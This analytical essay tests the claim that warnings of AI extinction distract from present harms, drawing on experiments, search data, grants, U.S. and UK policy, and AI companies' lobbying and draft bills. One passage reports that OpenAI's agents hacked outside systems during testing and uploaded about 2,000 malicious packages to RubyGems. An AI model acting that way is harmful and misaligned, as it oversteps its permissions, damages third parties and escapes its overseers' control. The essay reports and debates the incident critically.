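| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

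The last column shows how likely chance alone would be to produce an effect that large, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Only one result in the table meets that standard, and it goes against the distraction claim. In the first study, reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm.

The second study's result best fits the distraction claim. People who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The fall of 0.42 points narrowly missed statistical significance, which alone is not enough reason to dismiss it. A better reason to doubt it is that the third study found a small rise instead, indistinguishable from zero. The third study should give the steadier estimate because its 4,800 participants rated every statement about immediate harms, whereas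 those in the second study each rated one chosen at random.

The warning headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Participants in the third study still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

The paper's title is a little stronger than its results, which don't rule out a small effect. Participants could also rate both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, while a legislator with time for only one bill has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in the first two studies, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. Participants also read just five headlines, once, which is a poor approximation of months of news coverage.

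Evidence from outside the laboratory covers a longer period but is harder to interpret. Swoboda and colleagues rely on figures gathered in 2023 by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and has disclosed that he is closer to people who worry about existential risk than to those who focus on current harms. He used Google data to estimate how interest in existential risk affected searches for other topics, controlling for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for Bender tended to rise by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for copyright to fall by 0.3. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, and the estimate for algorithmic bias was slightly positive but compatible with zero.

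Grunewald considers this weak evidence, because his model probably leaves out other causes and people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The figure for Bender may only reflect journalists calling well-known critics more often when extinction is in the news, and more interest in a critic isn't necessarily more interest in wage theft. Still, searches for copyright, AI ethics and algorithmic bias were all higher after the spring of 2023 than in the months before. Prominent AI ethics advocates also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the burst of extinction coverage, and Bender was one of three whose follower counts suddenly jumped.

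He also looked at funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Hanna's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years. In August 2023, the month the article appeared, it gave another $1.1 million over two years, raising its annual support from about $330,000 to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Grunewald points out that foundations can take months or longer to change their priorities. The grants are therefore evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but not against a slow decline.

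Two years later, extinction still hadn't captured the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the May statement and an international summit on AI safety. Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand action on AI, including on catastrophic risk, so they can't have hoped for this result. Since so few people looked up AI extinction, it is unlikely to have drawn much public attention away from other issues.

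However, Trippenbach and colleagues note that when voters pay little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide the policy. A few officials worried about extinction could then change a government's priorities without any change in public opinion, and neither surveys nor search data would detect it.

### What governments wrote down

The July 2023 commitments were Bender and Hanna's main evidence about government. Three of the eight commitments in the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), deal with bias. The companies agreed to test new models for bias, report publicly on their models' effects on fairness, and prioritize research on preventing discrimination and protecting privacy. They also promised tools for identifying AI-generated images and sound, which could help against deepfakes.

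The text of the companies' commitments doesn't support Bender and Hanna's complaint that they put imagined threats ahead of real ones. The closest the companies came to mentioning extinction was a promise to test whether models could copy themselves, in the same list as weapons, hacking and discrimination. The accompanying White House fact sheet mentions the "insidiousness and prevalence" of bias and threats to privacy.

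Bender and Hanna would have had a better complaint if they had focused on which systems the commitments covered. The promises to test and report on models applied only to generative models more powerful than any already released. GPT-4 was therefore exempt, and so was the face recognition and timekeeping software behind many of the harms in the article. The companies also promised nothing about wage theft, the pay of data workers or compensation for artists. This focus on future models is some evidence that extinction warnings draw attention from present harms, even though the promised testing covered bias.

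President Biden went much further on October 30, 2023, in an executive order published as the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Several of its instructions match harms in Bender and Hanna's article closely:

- **Wages:** The labor secretary had to make clear that employers who use AI to monitor work must still pay for all the hours worked.
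- **Housing:** The housing secretary had 180 days to issue guidance on tenant-screening software that might break fair housing law.
- **Policing and courts:** The attorney general had a year to report on AI in sentencing, bail, police surveillance and crime forecasting.
- **Public benefits:** The health secretary had to publish a plan for states' use of automated systems, including ways to detect unjust denials and appeal to a human reviewer.

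The order also covered more distant dangers. Its definition of a high-risk model included one that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation." The officials who wrote it had therefore taken in the warnings about losing control without forgetting about bias, contrary to the argument that such warnings make politicians forget present harms. Much of what Biden ordered on those harms was mild, though. He asked for reports and guidance, and only encouraged independent agencies such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to consider using their powers. That is a reason to doubt how much the order would have achieved, but it isn't a sign that concern about extinction had drawn attention from present harms.

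The British evidence supports the distraction claim more strongly. Two days after Biden signed his order, the British government opened an international summit at Bletchley Park. Its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), set out two main concerns: misuse of the most advanced AI, for instance in biological or cyberattacks, and loss of control over it. The government's program for the first day listed four discussions of risk. Three covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability and loss of control, and the fourth covered election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality.

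The UK government wrote that the summit's focus was "not to minimise the wider societal risks," and that existing international and national efforts could deal with those better. This division of work is reasonable if those efforts do address the wider risks, but a summit agenda can't show whether they did. Trade unions and civil society groups called the summit a "missed opportunity," partly because it focused on speculative risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, judged the summit a substantive contribution to governing AI, but agreed that it had brought long-term risks to the forefront.

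Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), most of them at the Alan Turing Institute in London, broadened this criticism in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*. They argue that the summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, in which seven large economies discussed rules for AI, put speculative catastrophes first and left a "visibility gap" around documented harms. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms they found into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage.

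The review shows that officials had plenty of research on present harms to draw on. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues counted papers rather than agenda items, laws or budgets, so their review doesn't show that officials ignored this research. Their account fits Bletchley well but not Washington, where Biden's order covered many of the harms they were worried about.

President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). In another order that month, he had officials review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation removed the instructions on wages, tenant screening and policing, along with the provisions on models that might escape human control. Extinction warnings are unlikely to explain the loss of the instructions on present harms, because the new administration dropped the response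 to both kinds of danger together.

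## Whether extinction warnings serve AI companies

In 2023 Bender and Hanna wrote little about what a company could gain by calling its own product deadly. They and their allies have since suggested that the warnings might advertise the technology's power, help the leading companies get the rules they want, or draw attention away from harms the companies could be held responsible for now. These ideas need to be tested separately, because the same conduct can be evidence for one and against another.

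### The argument after 2023

Bender and Hanna expanded their case in a 2025 book, *The AI Con*. Its sixth chapter compares "doomers," who raise the alarm about AI, with "boosters," who promote it. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, an issue of their newsletter (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026), quotes a passage calling the groups "two sides of the same coin." According to the book, both believe that autonomous, powerful AI is inevitable and that it will turn out well if people handle it correctly. A warning of extinction therefore repeats an advertisement's main claim, that the product will be enormously powerful.

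This description fits some people much better than others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks stopping AI development is infeasible. But anyone who campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI presumably thinks people can still prevent it.

The newsletter came out on September 17, 2026, amid renewed alarm about AI. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic, saying AI companies were "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at the company, supported him and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Bender and her co-writers complained that policymakers who should know better were falling for "the narrative of Big Tech."

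On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Bender told the Seattle television station KIRO 7 that the flood of money into AI could help companies influence officials and turn their attention to hypothetical dangers (*UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage*, 2026). She wanted regulators to listen to people who live near data centers and to workers whose bosses say a machine can do their job. This account is more plausible than the 2023 article's because it includes a mechanism, lobbying, that would work even if the warnings had attracted none of the money.

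### Fear as advertising

Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that extinction warnings work as advertising. When insiders warn that their product could wipe out humanity, he says, they imply that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. He borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes a similar argument in Fortune.

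Seymour thinks that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and that fear of AI was part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015. This makes his argument stronger, because a company can profit from its employees' honest fears without any conspiracy.

It is harder to show that the warnings bring in money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for slower AI development in September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market. But investors also had a simpler reason to be interested, because Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and had been profitable for the past two quarters. Jacobin adds that the warnings haven't hurt business, which is a much weaker claim than saying they have helped it.

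Amodei (2026) provides some evidence that caution benefits AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices, and that customers sometimes respond in a similar way. He presents this as a virtue because it pushes other companies to copy the practices. It also gives Anthropic a commercial reason to look careful. But he describes a reward for safety measures, which a company could advertise without mentioning extinction.

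OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits poorly with the argument that extinction warnings are advertising. Its AI agents had hacked outside systems during testing, including Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that researchers then found the agents had also uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a repository of software code. OpenAI insisted that these actions were "benign," although a company that thought frightening stories sold its products would have had a reason to emphasize the danger.

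The warnings have also hurt AI companies politically. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, who were becoming a "monumental political liability."

Many people who give the warnings have nothing to sell, which is a more general problem for the advertising argument. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" in September 2026. Coxon gave up his job, although former employees may still own shares. Phillips (2026) adds in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* that many people calling for stronger precautions are independent academics, regulators and whistleblowers. One of his examples, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, is weak because Bailey warned about AI's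 threat to banks rather than to humanity's survival.

Ball answers that the industry has set the terms of the debate for so long that outsiders now repeat its story. He quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle," in which reporters assume that the people who build AI must know best. That criticism of reporters is fair, but it is less convincing as an explanation of where the fear came from, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* set out the danger in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

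### Why build something you fear?

The computer scientist Cal Newport objects to the warnings even if they are sincere. In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that the only moral response for AI companies that believe their own warnings is to stop immediately and try to stop everyone else, and that companies that don't believe them are profiting from the anxiety of millions.

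Amodei believes that if Anthropic stopped, others would carry on, because many organizations can build powerful AI. He thinks a careful company at the front can instead develop safety methods for everyone and push its competitors to behave better. He admits a tension in this, because staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

The Ford comparison doesn't account for this, since a carmaker that withdraws a dangerous truck makes its own customers safer whatever its competitors do. But Amodei's argument is convenient for him, because it supports building the most advanced AI, which a company interested only in profit would do anyway. Seymour complains that the risk has become the justification for creating it. Anthropic's decision to keep building is therefore poor evidence of whether Amodei believes his argument, since he could make the same decision if he had invented the argument as an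 excuse.

### Rules that suit the leading companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In 2026, both Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots" with Bender, and White House adviser David Sacks accused AI companies of it, but they objected to opposite things.

Gebru thinks the companies want to avoid binding law. In an October 1 interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), she said that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation." Sacks, by contrast, was attacking Amodei's plan for binding law. *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (Political Wire, 2026) gives the usual reason for suspecting such a plan, that established companies may want regulation to block new competitors.

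These accusations lead to different predictions. If Gebru is right, companies should welcome voluntary promises and resist strict laws. If companies want to block competitors, they should ask for strict laws that only large ones can afford to obey.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risks, was an early test. It would have required developers to write safety plans for their largest models and to be able to shut those models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

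OpenAI's position supports Gebru's argument. Altman signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, and 15 months later his company opposed a bill meant to prevent catastrophes. This is hard to explain as an attempt to block competitors, because the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have spared most small companies.

Anthropic endorsed a milder California bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Anthropic already published such plans, so the endorsement committed it to little that was new. The company may have wanted its competitors to be more careful, or it may have wanted a law it already obeyed, and the endorsement would fit either motive.

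By June 2026 Amodei considered laws like this inadequate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on measures such as transparency laws and export controls on computer chips because nothing stronger had seemed possible. Export controls make it harder for authoritarian governments to build advanced AI, a prospect Amodei says he fears, and they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

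### Anthropic's draft bill

A draft federal bill that leaked to Politico in October is the best evidence that companies shape safety rules to suit themselves. Anthropic had been showing the bill to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would assess the models, but the companies could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

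Requiring an *imminent* risk is a serious limitation. The danger Bengio describes comes from systems whose goals nobody can inspect reliably, so a government might not be able to show that a disaster was imminent until it was too late to prevent it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. He also considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its stated fears.

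Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the company's draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the bill put proposals Anthropic had advocated for months into legal language. He said it left out some newer ideas, such as Amodei's on slowing development, because the company was still working out whether and how to write them as policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept.

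The draft bill fits Gebru's accusation well, since Anthropic, which warns of catastrophe, was asking for rules that would rarely bind it. But the draft's fiercest critics were AI safety advocates, which is a problem for the view that people who warn of extinction work in the companies' interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, quotes the phrase "viscerally angry" to describe these critics and reports that Anthropic agreed to revise the bill.

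### Calls for binding limits

In November Amodei made a stricter proposal, a law requiring risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of Axios reporting, he also suggested letting the government block training or releases, and making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. OpenAI's leaders said companies should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) took these appeals as a confession that the companies don't trust themselves to control what they are making.

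They may be right, but the proposals could also help the company that makes them. Karpf observes that Anthropic was leading the race, and a rule that slows everyone down could keep it in front. But the waiting period would also hurt the leader by delaying the use of its best model for research while competitors caught up. Which effect would be larger depends on details that aren't settled in an outline, such as which models the rule would cover.

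*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports another objection from Sacks, who asked in September why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. Companies are free to slow down, but one that does so alone may lose its place to a less careful competitor, which is the usual argument for regulating an industry. The question is still useful because it draws attention to what a company does when no law requires it to act. Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators inside the company, and Amodei says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. Outsiders can confirm the use of evaluators more easily than the sacrifices.

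The text of Anthropic's next bill would be a better test of Amodei's sincerity. If it includes the waiting period and a broad power to block models, it will be hard to argue that the company only wants weak rules. Gebru's suspicion will look much better founded if those proposals appear in essays but never in the drafts Anthropic gives to Congress.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is less informative. President Trump and executives from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a set of voluntary safety standards. Like the July 2023 commitments that Bender and Hanna called "toothless," these are promises that a company can break without breaking a law. Two weeks before the signing, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act on the industry's warnings. The executives might have signed because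 they preferred voluntary standards, or because the government was offering nothing else.

### Avoiding blame for present harms

Bender believes that companies also use the warnings to hide harms they are already causing. In May 2026 she told the BBC, according to the Tech Policy Lab, that the companies are in effect telling people to "look over here" and ignore environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Gebru made the same complaint to WIRED, which quoted her in a headline as saying that the doom talk is "meant to distract us."

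Gebru made a legal argument for this in her October interview. She said companies market their systems as superintelligent to avoid liability under existing laws, when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems." Courts already know how to deal with a company that sells a faulty product. If people see the product as an agent with a will of its own, the company may look less responsible for what the product does.

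OpenAI's response to the RubyGems incident is some evidence for this. The company had been open about the dangers of future AI, but became defensive about damage it might have to pay for. The newsletter by Bender and colleagues recommends an article disputing the idea that OpenAI's models "escaped containment." That wording affects who gets the blame, because a reader who hears that the agents escaped may forget that OpenAI built them and ran the test.

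Yet the same incidents can lead people to hold companies responsible. Futrelle describes the agents as a swarm that escaped its makers' control, and concludes that governments should regulate AI aggressively. Hacking is both a present harm and a small example of the loss of control that safety researchers worry about, so a company can't easily use one to distract from the other.

Anthropic's draft bill could provide stronger evidence for Bender and Gebru. Its list of dangers omits nearly all the harms in the 2023 article, including discrimination, wage theft and surveillance. The omission would matter little if the bill overrode only state laws on catastrophic risk. If it also overrode state laws on discrimination or deepfakes, Anthropic would be using a law about catastrophe to remove protections against present harms, which is close to what Bender and Hanna warned about.

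### Critics of the companies who fear extinction

Some of the strongest replies to Bender and Hanna in 2026 came from writers on the left who share their distrust of AI companies. Phillips calls Bender and Hanna perhaps the most vocal proponents of the view that talk of extinction is hype, and grants that earlier excitement over cryptocurrency and the metaverse gives people reason to be suspicious. But he points out that the boy who cried wolf lived in a world with real wolves. He argues that people still have to examine the evidence for the warnings, even if they benefit AI companies.

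Futrelle, writing in The Nation, thinks the hacking incidents are already enough evidence to act on. Garrison Lovely argues in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) that managing AI's risks will mean confronting the industry's concentrated power. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* asks why, whether or not extinction is likely, private companies should have so much power over the future. These writers see the companies' motives as a reason to regulate them more strictly.

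Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September, announcing a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI and temporarily pause advanced AI research. Bender and her co-writers think politicians like these have been misled by the industry's story. But that story would seem to hurt the industry if it persuaded Congress to ban what the leading companies are trying to build, and Amodei opposes even a pause.

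A company's interest in a warning affects how much the warning is worth as evidence. If a company would warn of extinction ($W$) whether or not the danger ($D$) were real, then $P(W \mid D) = P(W \mid \text{not } D)$. Bayes' rule then gives $P(D \mid W) = P(D)$, so hearing the warning should not change a listener's estimate of the danger. Someone who completely distrusts Altman and Amodei can therefore ignore what they say about extinction, but still has to deal with Bengio's arguments and with what AI systems can do. Similarly, Bender and Hanna's newsletter lists their own book first among its recommended reading, but this is not evidence that the book is wrong.
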